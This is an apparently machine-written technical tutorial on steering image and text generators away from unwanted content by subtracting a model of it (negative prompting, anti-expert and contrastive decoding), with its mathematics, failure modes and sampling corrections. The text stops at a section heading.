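# Steering generative models away from harmful outputs by subtracting a model of the unwanted behaviour

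## What it means to subtract one generative model from another

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text or other data resembling the examples it was trained on. Those examples usually include material that nobody wants in the output, and retraining a large model without it is expensive. It costs less to leave the model unchanged and alter how the software draws from it. At every step of generation, the software computes a second prediction, which represents the unwanted content, and subtracts some multiple of it from the model's original prediction. This is called negative guidance or negative prompting for image generators, and contrastive or anti-expert decoding for language models.

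Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, can produce nudes when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave it prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries, made 100 images for each, and ran a nudity detector called NudeNet on them. The detector marked 35% of the images as nudes on average, and over 75% for Japan. The training data explain much of this, since 90 of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" were explicit. At each step of generating an image, the paper's method computes what the model would draw if the prompt were a list of unwanted things (hate, violence, nudity, weapons and so on), and pushes the image away from that.

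The same problem arises in text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed...", which an ordinary language model may well continue with "her", leading to a violent scene. A second language model, tuned on toxic comments, gives "her" a higher probability than "his". Subtracting the second model's scores from the first's makes "her" less likely.

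Both cases involve a base model, which is being steered, and a dispreferred model, which represents the behaviour to avoid. The dispreferred model can be a separate network, as in the text example, or the base model itself given an unwanted prompt, as in the image example.

### Distributions, energies and scores

A generative model represents a probability distribution p(x) over its possible outputs. For images, x is a full grid of pixel values. Almost all such grids look like static, and a good model gives them practically no probability. Sampling means drawing outputs x at the frequencies given by p(x).

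It helps to write the same distribution in terms of an energy, a function E(x) that is low for probable outputs and high for improbable ones:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing exp(−E(x)) over every possible image, which nobody can do, but many operations don't need it. Multiplying two distributions adds their energies, and dividing one by another subtracts them, with Z affecting only the overall scale. The tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes most of the field's model families in terms of energies.

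The score is the gradient of log p(x), which equals the gradient of −E(x) because Z does not depend on x. At any image, the score gives the direction in which changing the pixels increases the image's probability fastest.

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work by estimating scores. Developers add a known amount of random noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that the score equals the predicted noise times a negative number that depends only on the noise level. The result is an estimate, and an unconstrained network need not output the exact gradient of any density. To make an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes a small part of it, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at a slightly lower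 noise level until a sharp image remains. Each noise level has its own score, beginning with that of a very smooth distribution and ending with that of clean images. If the network is also given a prompt c, it estimates s(x|c), the score of images that fit the prompt, instead of s(x).

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Tokens are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow. Instead, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit. The software exponentiates the logits, rescales the results into probabilities that add up to one, and draws a token from them. It then appends the token to the text and runs the network again. A logit is a log-probability up to a constant, or an energy with its sign reversed, so adding and subtracting logits does for the next token what adding and subtracting energies does for a whole image.

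### Guidance, and guidance with the sign reversed

Modern image generators already combine two predictions at every step, for a reason that has nothing to do with safety. Following a prompt's score alone tends to give images that match the prompt only loosely. An early fix added the gradient of a separate image classifier, which had to be trained on noisy images. A classifier can also name an image correctly while ignoring most of what is in it, as the survey *Generative Models* (2026) points out. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the classifier. During training they deleted the prompt at random from some of the examples, so that a single network learned both s(x|c) and s(x), and during sampling they followed a combination equivalent to

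s(x) + λ(s(x|c) − s(x))

When λ = 0, the prompt has no effect. When λ = 1, the sampler uses the prompt's score, s(x|c), and above 1 it goes past that score in the same direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x fits the prompt, p(c|x), is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), so the difference in brackets, s(x|c) − s(x), is the gradient of log p(c|x). The two predictions together therefore act as a classifier, without one having to be trained. Raising λ gives images that fit the prompt better and resemble one another more.

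Now let c describe something unwanted, and reverse the sign:

s(x) − λ(s(x|c) − s(x))

This is plain negative guidance, where λ (also written α, w or γ) is the subtraction strength. Image generators need it partly because their text encoders handle negation badly. For example, Koulischer and colleagues say that prompting for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache" almost guarantees a mustache. With negative guidance, the user instead types "a mustache" into a second field, called the negative prompt, and the sampler moves away from it.

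Collecting terms gives (1 + λ)s(x) − λs(x|c), and the matching density is

p(x)^(1+λ) / p(x|c)^λ

An output gains weight if the base model assigns it a higher probability than the dispreferred model does, and loses weight if the base model assigns it a lower one. This quotient of probabilities may not sum to a finite total over all outputs, which is one reason Koulischer and colleagues prefer to multiply p(x) by 1 − p(c|x), the probability that x is acceptable.

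The text version has the same coefficients. In the variant of *DExperts* that uses only a toxic model, called an "anti-expert", Liu and colleagues replace the base logits z with (1 + λ)z − λz⁻, where z⁻ are the anti-expert's logits. Exponentiating this gives the quotient above, applied to one token. As an invented example, suppose the base model gives "her" a probability of 0.4 and "his" 0.2, while the anti-expert gives them 0.6 and 0.1. At λ = 1 the new weights are 0.4²/0.6 ≈ 0.27 for "her" and 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4 for "his", so "his" becomes the more likely of the two. At λ = 2, the strength used in *DExperts*, "his" outweighs "her" by more than four to one. Because a vocabulary is finite, the software can always rescale the weights into probabilities, a step that isn't available for images.

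### Two formulas that share a name

In practice a user wants something as well as wanting to avoid something, so there is a wanted prompt p and a negative prompt n. Software combines them in at least two ways. One keeps the subtraction as a separate term:

s(x) + g(s(x|p) − s(x)) − λ(s(x|n) − s(x))

Here g is the ordinary guidance scale, and λ can be set independently of it. The safety term of Schramowski and colleagues has this form, with a λ that varies across the image and drops to zero where the prompt is not steering the image towards the unwanted concept. Each step requires three network predictions.

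The other form, which Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, identify as the default in many image generators, puts the negative prompt where the empty prompt used to be:

s(x|n) + g(s(x|p) − s(x|n))

The default form needs only two predictions. Practitioners find that it gives results similar to those of the separate form with λ = g, at a slightly different guidance scale. The algebra partly supports this, since the two expressions differ by s(x|n) − s(x), with no large multiplier. But the default drops both the plain s(x) and the separate weight λ. It can be rearranged as g·s(x|p) − (g − 1)·s(x|n), so at a guidance scale of 8 the negative prompt has a weight of −7, whatever the user intended and whether or not the image contains any trace of the unwanted thing. Raising g to match the wanted prompt more closely also strengthens the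 subtraction.

*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses "negative prompting" to mean a separate term with a fixed λ, but most software uses the name for a different formula. Results for one formula therefore do not automatically carry over to the other.

### Two ways to fail, and how to measure them

Subtracting too weakly leaves the unwanted content in place, while subtracting too strongly produces off-support samples, which the base model would almost never have generated, such as images with smeared or garish patches or incoherent text. Choi and colleagues report that a fixed strength distorts harmless details in images where the unwanted concept was never going to appear, yet still lets through prompts that an attacker has designed to get past it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (November 2026) describes the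 same two failures and attributes them to combining many unwanted things in one broad negative prompt.

The second failure is that subtraction can favour a token that both models rate as very unlikely. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the log-probabilities of a small language model from those of a large one to avoid the dull, repetitive text that small models are most prone to. In one of its examples, the correct next token is "1961". The junk token "NetMessage" has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Because the small model's probability is so much lower, the difference of log-probabilities is 10.6, the highest of any token, and unrestricted subtraction would select "NetMessage". The method therefore needs a plausibility cutoff, which excludes tokens that the large model itself rates as very unlikely.

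To measure how much harmful output remains, researchers run a detector over the outputs and report how often it flags one. The detector may be NudeNet for images, and for text it is often Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. Liu and colleagues generate 25 continuations of each prompt, then record the highest toxicity score and whether any score reached 0.5. A stricter measure for images is attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that still yield something the detector marks as unsafe. Detectors make mistakes. Toxicity classifiers, for example, rely partly on spurious cues, so Liu and colleagues also paid people to compare outputs.

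A sampler that returned grey static for every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations must also measure how much a safety method degrades ordinary outputs. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in an image classifier, and a lower score means the sets are more similar. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a network that represents images and text in a shared space. Choi and colleagues compute both on harmless captions to check how the safety method affects users who didn't ask for anything unsafe. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which is how surprising the output is to a reference language model. Because FID relies on a classifier's features, a method may improve its score without making the images look better to people, a concern Ho and Salimans raised about classifier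 guidance. Perplexity is lower for predictable text, and Li and colleagues note that the most probable continuations tend to be short and repetitive.

The cleanest measure is the distance between a method's output and the distribution a correct method would produce, when that distribution is known. Even a partial version of this measure is informative. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion with Van Gogh's style as the thing to avoid. It includes an "oracle floor", which compares 2,048 images with another 2,048 to show what a correct method would score. The floor has an FID of 18.52 and an avoided-style rate of 0.238. Without it, a reader could mistake those scores for signs of damage and a safety failure.

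### Where the idea came from

The arithmetic goes back to *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002), which proposed combining models by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result. In a mixture of models, the usual alternative, an output can be likely even if only one model gives it a high probability. In a product, any one model can make an output unlikely by giving it a very low probability, so several vague models can jointly define a sharp distribution. Hinton's models all enter the product with positive powers, so none of them is subtracted.

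Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, used the negative power as a logical NOT, alongside AND and OR. On simple rendered scenes, a model of object position alone produced a given colour 20.1% of the time. Subtracting that colour's energy cut this to 9.6%, but also lowered the share of objects in the right position from 98.4% to 87.2%. When they negated a concept in isolation, the sampler produced "chaotic textures" that lacked the concept but were useless. They therefore always paired the negated concept with a wanted one, and set the strength of the negation to only 0.01.

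In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the NOT operation to diffusion models by treating their scores as gradients of energies, so it could be used with large text-to-image systems without further training. They kept the rule that a negated concept must be combined with a positive one because, they observe, the opposite of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise. Language researchers arrived at the same operation separately. *DExperts* cites Hinton's products of experts directly, and contrastive decoding followed in 2022.

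## The distribution that subtraction asks for

The formula alone can produce outputs like the "chaotic textures" that Du, Li and Mordatch got from negating a concept in isolation, though badly trained models or a faulty sampler might also explain their result. To isolate the formula's effect, we can assume that the base model and the dispreferred model are both perfect, and that the sampler draws exactly from the distribution that the formula defines (its target). The target may put its probability on ordinary outputs that lack the unwanted content, or on outputs that the base model would almost never generate.

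### Removing a set and dividing by a density

A user who types "gun" into the negative prompt field has set subtraction in mind: every picture the model might draw, minus the ones with a gun. Dai and Du show that subtracting energies does exactly this when the energies are simple enough. Let B be the set of pictures to draw from and A the set of pictures with a gun, and give each set an energy that is 0 inside it and a large constant C outside it. The combined energy is

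E_B(x) − E_A(x) + C

A picture in B without a gun has energy 0 − C + C = 0. A picture in B with a gun has energy C, and any picture outside B has energy C or more. Nearly all the probability therefore goes to pictures in B that are not in A. The operation needs a base set B because the region outside a bounded set is unbounded, and no uniform distribution over it exists.

This works because E_A never exceeds C. A picture with an umbrella held like a rifle and a picture of an empty beach both have E_A = C, so subtracting E_A affects them equally. The energy of a probability density, −log p(x|c), keeps rising without limit as x becomes less like the unwanted content, so subtracting it makes x more and more probable.

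Bayes' rule gives another way to see this. The density behind plain negative guidance, p(x)^(1+λ)/p(x|c)^λ, is proportional to

p(x) / p(c|x)^λ

If c is nudity, p(c|x) might be one in a thousand for a portrait of someone in a winter coat and one in a billion for a frame of static. For the user's purposes, neither image contains nudity, but at λ = 1 the formula multiplies the portrait's weight by a thousand and the static's by a billion. At λ = 2, the static's multiplier is a trillion times the portrait's. A more accurate classifier doesn't help. As Koulischer and colleagues point out, an ideal classifier would set p(c|x) to zero for many harmless images, and the formula would then divide by zero.

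### Where the quotient puts its probability

Dai and Du write the quotient as p1(x)/p2(x)^α, where p1 is the distribution to keep and p2 the one to avoid. Plain negative guidance at strength λ raises this quotient to the power 1 + λ, with α = λ/(1 + λ). So λ = 1 gives α = 0.5, and α approaches 1 as λ grows.

The quotient may have no finite total, in which case no distribution matches it. For two Gaussians centred at zero, with variances σ1² and σ2², Dai and Du's condition is that it exists only if

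ασ1² < σ2²

Dividing p1 by p2^α adds αx²/(2σ2²) to log p1, which falls as x²/(2σ1²). The quotient therefore has a finite integral only if σ2² > ασ1².

Even when the quotient exists, it can lie in the wrong place. Take p1 = N(0, 1) and p2 = N(2, 1), two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two units apart. The logarithm of the quotient is

−x²/2 + α(x − 2)²/2 = −(1 − α)x²/2 − 2αx + constant

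Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with mean −2α/(1 − α) and variance 1/(1 − α).

| α | Equivalent λ | Mean of the quotient | Variance | Base probability at or below that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | −8 | 5 | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 9 | −18 | 10 | about 10⁻⁷² |
| 1 | infinite | none | none | none |

At α = 1 the quotient is proportional to exp(−2x), which grows without bound as x decreases, so it is not a valid distribution. At α = 0.8 it is valid, but about 96% of it lies below −4, a region the base model samples about three times in 100,000. Subtraction has removed the unwanted content around x = 2, along with nearly all the ordinary outputs around x = 0.

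The extra power of 1 + λ in plain negative guidance brings the variance back to 1 but leaves the mean where it was. In this example the target is N(−2λ, 1), so each unit of λ moves it two units to the left. The default formula in many image generators gives the negative prompt a weight of −7 at a guidance scale of 8, which would put the mean at −14. Neither model has any training data there. Dai and Du note that combining models gives correct results only if each model is accurate where the combined distribution puts its probability, so the assumption of perfect models is least realistic where this target lies.

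The problem is worse when the dispreferred model is narrower than the base. In *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) plot the quotient for p1 = N(−1.25, 1) and p2 = N(1.25, 0.5). At a power of 0.1, the density shifts away from p2. At 0.5, the plotted density is concentrated below −3. The Gaussian condition fails at this power because 0.5 times the variance of p1 equals the variance of p2. The quotient is then proportional to exp(−2.5x), which keeps rising as x decreases, so any plot shows only part of the curve. They prove that for every power between 0 and 1, infinitely many pairs of distributions fail in this way.

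When the dispreferred Gaussian is narrower than the base, the condition becomes λ < σ2²/(σ1² − σ2²). For example, if the dispreferred Gaussian's standard deviation is half that of the base, λ must be below one third. In many dimensions the condition must hold in every direction, so it fails if the dispreferred Gaussian is too narrow in even one.

Unlike Gaussian variables, pixel values are bounded. In *On the Collapse of Generative Paths*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) derive a test for whether the quotient exists when a diffusion model has added noise to bounded data. At each noise level, the test divides each model's exponent by the square of the amount of noise in that model's schedule, then adds up the results. If the noise-free quotient exists and the sum is positive for every coordinate, the noisy quotient exists too. If the sum is negative for any coordinate, it does not.

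A diffusion model uses the same noise schedule with and without a negative prompt, so far from the data both noisy densities fall off like Gaussians of equal width. The exponents 1 + λ and −λ add up to 1, so the plain formula passes this test at every λ. The equal-width example above is therefore more relevant to image generators, and the more likely problem with ordinary negative prompting is a target that exists but lies too far out.

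Whether the distribution exists matters more when developers combine separately trained models with different noise schedules. Lee and colleagues construct a ratio of four Gaussians that has a finite total at pure noise and at zero noise, but not halfway between. The sampler still runs and produces outputs, so the software gives no warning. When the sum is positive but close to zero, the distribution's radius grows roughly as one over the square root of the sum, as in the example above, where the standard deviation is 1/√(1 − α).

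### Subtracting something broader

Classifier-free guidance, which is standard in image generators, also divides one density by another. It works at strengths that would ruin the output in the examples above because it has a different density in the denominator.

If the unwanted content makes up a fraction π of the base model's outputs, the base is a mixture:

p(x) = π·p(x|c) + (1 − π)·p(x|not c)

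It follows that p(x|c) can never exceed p(x)/π. The base covers everything the dispreferred model covers and more, so the dispreferred model is usually the narrower of the two. Classifier-free guidance puts the narrow density on top and the broad one underneath, and the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) never exceeds 1/π. Dai and Du write its target as the base density times a power of the classifier. In the notation used here, that is

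p(x)·p(c|x)^λ

The factor p(c|x)^λ lies between 0 and 1, so it can only scale the base density down. Reversing the sign of λ turns it into 1/p(c|x)^λ, which lies between 1 and infinity and so can scale the density up without limit.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, subtract another broad distribution, that of a weaker version of the model. They trained a small diffusion model on a branching two-dimensional shape, and without guidance it produced many samples well outside the shape. They argue that training penalises a model heavily for missing any training example, so a model of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, and a weaker model spreads it wider still. The ratio of the stronger model's density to the weaker one's therefore falls with distance from the data, and following the ratio's gradient moves samples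 toward the data.

The resulting method, autoguidance, uses the formula of plain negative guidance but replaces the dispreferred model with a smaller, less-trained version of the same model. On the two-dimensional shape, it pulled samples close to the data without systematically dropping any part of the shape, whereas classifier-free guidance removed the stray samples but also left whole branches without samples. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, a model with an FID of 2.56 without guidance reached 2.23 with classifier-free guidance and 1.34 with autoguidance. The subtracted model was one size smaller and had a sixteenth of the training. Without class labels, classifier-free guidance isn't available, but autoguidance lowered the FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

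The explanation predicts that the two models must share the same kind of flaw, and Karras and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging a good model. Switching off a random 5% of the network's internal signals raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and subtracting a copy with 10% switched off brought it back to 2.55. Adding extra noise to the model's inputs instead raised its FID to 3.96, and subtracting a copy with twice as much extra noise brought it back to 2.56. But when one model had the first kind of damage and the other had the second, the best result came from not subtracting at all.

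This test concerned image quality, not harmful content, and Karras and colleagues leave proving when autoguidance helps to future work. The test is still relevant to negative prompts. A model of nudity is not a blurrier copy of the base model, so the difference between the two doesn't particularly tend to point towards good images.

### Multiplying by the probability that an output is acceptable

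The complement target avoids the division. It multiplies the base density by a power of the probability that x is acceptable:

p(x)·(1 − p(c|x))^λ / Z

where Z again makes the total equal one. At λ = 0 this is the base distribution. At λ = 1 it is exactly the distribution of base outputs that are not c. As λ grows further, only outputs that are certain not to be c survive, a limit that *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* uses to interpret λ as a strength of avoidance. If c follows a strict rule, so that p(c|x) is always 0 or 1, every positive λ gives the same target. The portrait in the winter coat now gets a factor of 0.999 at λ = 1, and the frame of static a factor of 0.999999999. Being extremely unlike nudity no longer earns an output anything noticeable.

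To sample from this target with a diffusion model, one needs its score. The chain rule gives the gradient of the new factor's logarithm:

∇ log (1 − p(c|x))^λ = −λ · ∇p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x)) = −λ · [p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] · ∇ log p(c|x)

The last gradient is s(x|c) − s(x), the difference that guidance already uses. The full score is therefore

s(x) − λ · [p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] · (s(x|c) − s(x))

This derivation, from Koulischer and colleagues, gives plain negative guidance with its strength multiplied by the posterior odds, the probability that x is unwanted divided by the probability that it isn't. When p(c|x) is 50%, the odds are 1 and the formula is the same as the plain one. At 1% the guidance is about a hundredth as strong, and at 99% it is 99 times as strong. Early in sampling, when the image is mostly noise, p(c|x) is close to the overall frequency π, so the guidance is weak if the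 unwanted content is rare.

Plain negative guidance has no such switch. A Gaussian's score points towards its centre and grows in proportion to the distance from it, and Koulischer and colleagues argue that the scores of diffusion models behave in roughly this way. Reversing such a score therefore gives a strong push even in places unrelated to the unwanted content, which the odds cancel.

A base model with two humps shows the difference. Suppose 90% of its outputs follow N(0, 1) and the other 10%, the unwanted content, follow N(4, 1). The posterior odds that an output x is unwanted are exp(4x − 8)/9, which is about 330 at x = 4 and about 0.00004 at x = 0. At λ = 1, the complement target is exactly the first hump.

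The quotient target at λ = 1 is the square of the base density divided by N(4, 1). This multiplies out to a mixture of N(−4, 1), N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), with relative weights of about 7.2 million, 0.18 and 0.01. The unwanted hump at 4 and the wanted hump at 0 have both practically vanished, and nearly all the probability is around −4, on the far side of the good outputs. At λ = 16, the quotient's centre has moved to −64, whereas the complement target is still the wanted hump with about 5% trimmed from its right-hand side.

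People use the quotient because it needs only scores, which diffusion models provide. The complement target needs the value of p(c|x) = π·p(x|c)/p(x) at every step, which includes the frequency π. A diffusion model outputs neither, so the sampling software has to estimate both as it runs.

With a text prompt, the base distribution is p(x|prompt), and Choi and colleagues write the complement target as p(x|prompt)·(1 − p(c|x))/Z. Its exact score requires a prediction for images that fit both the prompt and the unwanted description. The method of Koulischer and colleagues instead uses the prediction for the unwanted description alone. For a prompt about a beach, it subtracts the prediction for nudity in general rather than the one for nudity on a beach. Choi and colleagues saw only limited gains from the method in their own tests, which they attribute to this substitution.

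### A limit on off-support samples

The complement target cannot move its probability to places the base model avoids, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let f(x) be any factor between 0 and 1, and let

q(x) = p(x)·f(x) / Z

where Z is the total of p(x)·f(x) over all outputs, assumed to be above zero. For any region R, the probability under q is the total of p(x)·f(x) over R, divided by Z. Since f(x) is at most 1, that total is at most the total of p(x) over R. Hence

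q(R) ≤ p(R) / Z

If the base model produces broken images once in a million draws, the new target does so at most 1/Z times in a million. The same argument applies to classifier-free guidance, whose factor is p(c|x)^λ, but not to the quotient, whose factor has no upper limit.

The strength of this protection depends on Z. At λ = 1, Z equals 1 − π, the share of base outputs that are acceptable. If a tenth of the outputs are unwanted, Z is 0.9 and no region becomes more than 11% more probable. The region below −8, which received half of the quotient's probability at α = 0.8, receives at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. For λ above 1, Z is at least (1 − π)^λ, because x^λ is convex in x. With π = 0.1 and λ = 4, no region becomes more than 52% more probable.

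The guarantee is weakest for the prompts most likely to produce unwanted outputs. Suppose an attacker writes a prompt for which 99% of the base model's outputs are unwanted. Z at λ = 1 is then 0.01, so the limit allows rare outputs to become a hundred times as frequent. The target distribution is still correct, because it contains only the acceptable 1% in their original proportions. But if half of that 1% are malformed images, half of the new outputs will be malformed too.

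Garipov and colleagues offer another bounded operation, which they call the contrast of two models. With a mixing weight m between 0 and 1, it is proportional to

p(x)² / (m·p(x) + (1 − m)·p(x|c))

Consider a mixture of samples in which a share m came from the base model and the rest from the dispreferred one. Up to a constant, the contrast multiplies p(x) by the probability that a sample x from this mixture came from the base model. This probability is between 0 and 1, so the unnormalised contrast never exceeds p(x)/m. Garipov and colleagues use this bound to prove that the contrast exists for every pair of distributions.

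The contrast doesn't require π, and the dispreferred model doesn't have to describe a part of the base model's outputs, so the operation suits two separately trained models. But it removes less than the complement target. Suppose the unwanted content makes up 10% of the base outputs and doesn't overlap with the rest. With m = 0.5, the contrast lowers its share to 1%, whereas the complement target at λ = 1 lowers it to zero. If the unwanted content makes up half the base outputs, the contrast leaves it at 25%. A smaller m removes more, but as m approaches zero the expression becomes p(x)²/p(x|c), the quotient target at λ = 1. The protection fades gradually as m falls, because Z shrinks with m.

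The limit holds even when p(c|x) is wrong, because it applies to any factor between 0 and 1. Errors in p(c|x) instead leave harmful outputs in or remove harmless ones. Suppose again that 10% of the outputs are unwanted, and that the classifier gives p(c|x) = 1 for four fifths of them and 0 for all other outputs. At λ = 1 the unwanted share falls to 2.2%, and increasing λ doesn't reduce it further. If the classifier instead gives 0.5 for the unwanted outputs it missed, λ = 4 cuts their weight to a sixteenth, but it does the same to any harmless output with p(c|x) = 0.5.

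Some errors come from the formula for p(c|x). Overestimating π by a factor of two doubles every estimate of p(c|x). If the dispreferred model is a separate network, π·p(x|c)/p(x) can even exceed 1. With p(x) = N(0, 1), p(x|c) = N(2, 1) and π = 0.1, this happens wherever x is above about 2.15. The software then has to cap the value, and the choice of cap matters a good deal, since a cap of 0.9 gives posterior odds of 9 and a cap of 0.99 gives odds of 99.

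Even a perfect p(c|x) does not remove harmful outputs that the description c doesn't cover. If c is nudity, and the base model produces nudity in 10% of its images and graphic violence in another 5%, removing all the nudity raises the share of violent images to 5.6%.

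## Whether sampling reaches the intended distribution

Even a sound target distribution is of little use if the software can't sample from it. Diffusion software combines the models' scores at every noise level. Combining scores corresponds to multiplying and dividing densities, but this matches the target only for clean images. At intermediate noise levels, the combined score usually differs from the score needed to sample from the target.

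### Adding noise before dividing

At each noise level t, a correct sampler would follow the score of the noised target, meaning the target after its samples have received noise. The software works in the opposite order, adding noise to each model separately and then combining the results. Let N_t(x|y) be the probability that adding noise to a clean image y gives x. For the quotient target, the two orders give different scores:

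∇ log ∫ [p(y)^(1+λ) / p(y|c)^λ] N_t(x|y) dy ≠ (1+λ) ∇ log ∫ p(y) N_t(x|y) dy − λ ∇ log ∫ p(y|c) N_t(x|y) dy

The two sides differ because the left is an average of a ratio and the right is a ratio of averages. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) gives the same inequality for products of models. It points out that, for the same reason, classifier-free guidance doesn't quite sample from the base density times a power of the classifier.

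An example with two Gaussians shows the gap. Let the base model be N(0, 1), the dispreferred model N(0, 0.25), and λ = 0.25. Reciprocals of variances combine in the same way as scores, so the target's reciprocal variance is 1.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.25, and its variance is 4. Adding noise with a variance of 1 raises the target's variance to 5. The same noise raises the two models' variances to 2 and 1.25, and combining their reciprocals gives 1.25/2 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.425, or a variance of about 2.4. At this noise level, the sampler therefore follows a distribution with less than half the correct variance.

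In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) work out what distribution such a sampler produces if it adds no fresh noise along the way. When the exponents add up to 1, as they do here, the final variance is the product of the models' variances, each raised to its exponent. That gives 0.25^(−0.25) ≈ 1.4 instead of the intended 4. For λ of one third or more, the intended distribution doesn't exist, but the sampler still returns a bell curve, with a variance of 4 at λ = 1.

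The error is helpful in this example because it keeps outputs closer to the base model than the formula implies. This may partly explain why negative prompts are more usable than the quotient target suggests. But the error does not occur for N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), where adding noise and dividing commute, so a sampler with perfect scores draws exactly from N(−2λ, 1), the target that lies too far out.

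### Extra steps at each noise level

Du and colleagues attribute the error to the sampler rather than the models. The combined scores describe a sequence of distributions that begins with a Gaussian and ends with the intended distribution, but this sequence differs from the one that ordinary denoising assumes. A sampler that converged to each distribution before moving to the next would produce samples from the intended distribution.

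Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can sample from the intended distribution. In its simplest form, the sampler stays at one noise level, takes a small step along the combined score, adds a little random noise, and repeats. With enough small steps, the samples come to follow the distribution that has that score. Running the denoising step several times before lowering the noise has nearly the same effect, so existing software needs little change.

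Finite step sizes leave some error. The standard remedy is a Metropolis correction, which compares the probabilities of the proposed and current points and sometimes rejects the move. An ordinary diffusion network outputs a score but not a probability, so Du and colleagues trained networks that define an energy, equal to the squared length of the network's output, and used its gradient as the score. This doubles the memory and computation, and the MCMC steps can make sampling five times slower.

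| Test | Ordinary denoising | MCMC, score network | MCMC, energy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of samples from a product of two 2D shapes | −6.47 | 2.40 | 2.73 |
| Images with five cubes all in the right places | 57.4% | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet images that a classifier assigns to the requested class | 18.6% | 89.9% | 94.6% |

The table gives the best MCMC variant in each case. On the 2D shapes, ordinary denoising with as many steps as MCMC reached only −2.92, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

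None of these tests removes a concept. The first multiplies two models, and the third adds a classifier's score. The cube test subtracts only the model of images with no location specified, which every term shares. Du and colleagues show negation, with an exponent of 0.5, only in pictures, and they report no scores for it. Some of the pictures show 2D shapes, where MCMC visibly outperforms ordinary denoising. The others are images for a prompt combining a horse, either a beach or a grass plain, and "not sunny".

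This form of energy was chosen partly because it can't fall below zero, which stops the sampler from diverging to infinity as it moves toward higher probability. Subtracting a second energy of the same form removes that lower bound. Even a perfect MCMC sampler converges to the quotient, so if the quotient lies outside the base model's support, the samples will too.

### When ordinary denoising is exact

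Extra steps are unnecessary if each model affects a separate part of the image. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) define a successful combination in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*. They pair each model with a function that extracts the aspect it should contribute, such as the pixels around one location. A distribution is a projective composition if applying each function to its samples gives the same distribution as applying that function to the corresponding model's samples. The definition allows images that no single model would produce, such as a scene with two objects made from models that each draw one.

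They combine k models with a shared background model p_b:

p_b(x) · [p_1(x)/p_b(x)] · [p_2(x)/p_b(x)] · … · [p_k(x)/p_b(x)]

Bradley and colleagues prove that ordinary denoising with exact scores samples the right distribution if the models meet a criterion called factorised conditionals. The pixels must divide into non-overlapping blocks, one for each model other than the background model and one left over. The blocks must be independent of one another under the background model. Each of the other models must match the background model outside its own block, and that block must be independent of the rest. Diffusion adds independent noise to every pixel, so the blocks stay independent at every noise level and the shared factors cancel. Combining the noised distributions therefore gives the same result as noising the combined distribution.

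They tested this on rendered scenes of simple objects, using nine models that each place one object at a different location. With an empty scene as the background, combining the models worked for several objects but got worse as more were added, because objects cast shadows on one another's blocks. When they kept the same nine models but replaced the background with an unconditional model, which draws one object at a random location, the combination failed completely, often producing no objects. In a third version, the training images each contained one to five objects. The unconditional model worked as a background in this version because the other objects amount to random clutter that all the models share.

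Many concepts, such as style, don't correspond to a block of pixels. The sampling guarantee extends to blocks of features that come from rotating the pixel space, but not to features in general. For example, yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, grey or brown ones. More elaborate samplers also failed on the pairs that combined poorly.

The guarantee covers subtracting a shared background but not removing a concept, because every concept in the formula has an exponent of +1 and only the background can have a negative one. The same algebra gives a partial result for removal if the unwanted object always occupies one block and the rest of the image is independent of it. Dividing by p(x|c)^λ then cancels everything outside the block, so ordinary denoising draws those pixels exactly as the base model would. Inside the block, the target is still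 a quotient of two densities, with the same problems as the bell curves above. A mustache might come close to meeting this condition, but nudity and violence affect too much of a picture.

### Reweighting a population of samples

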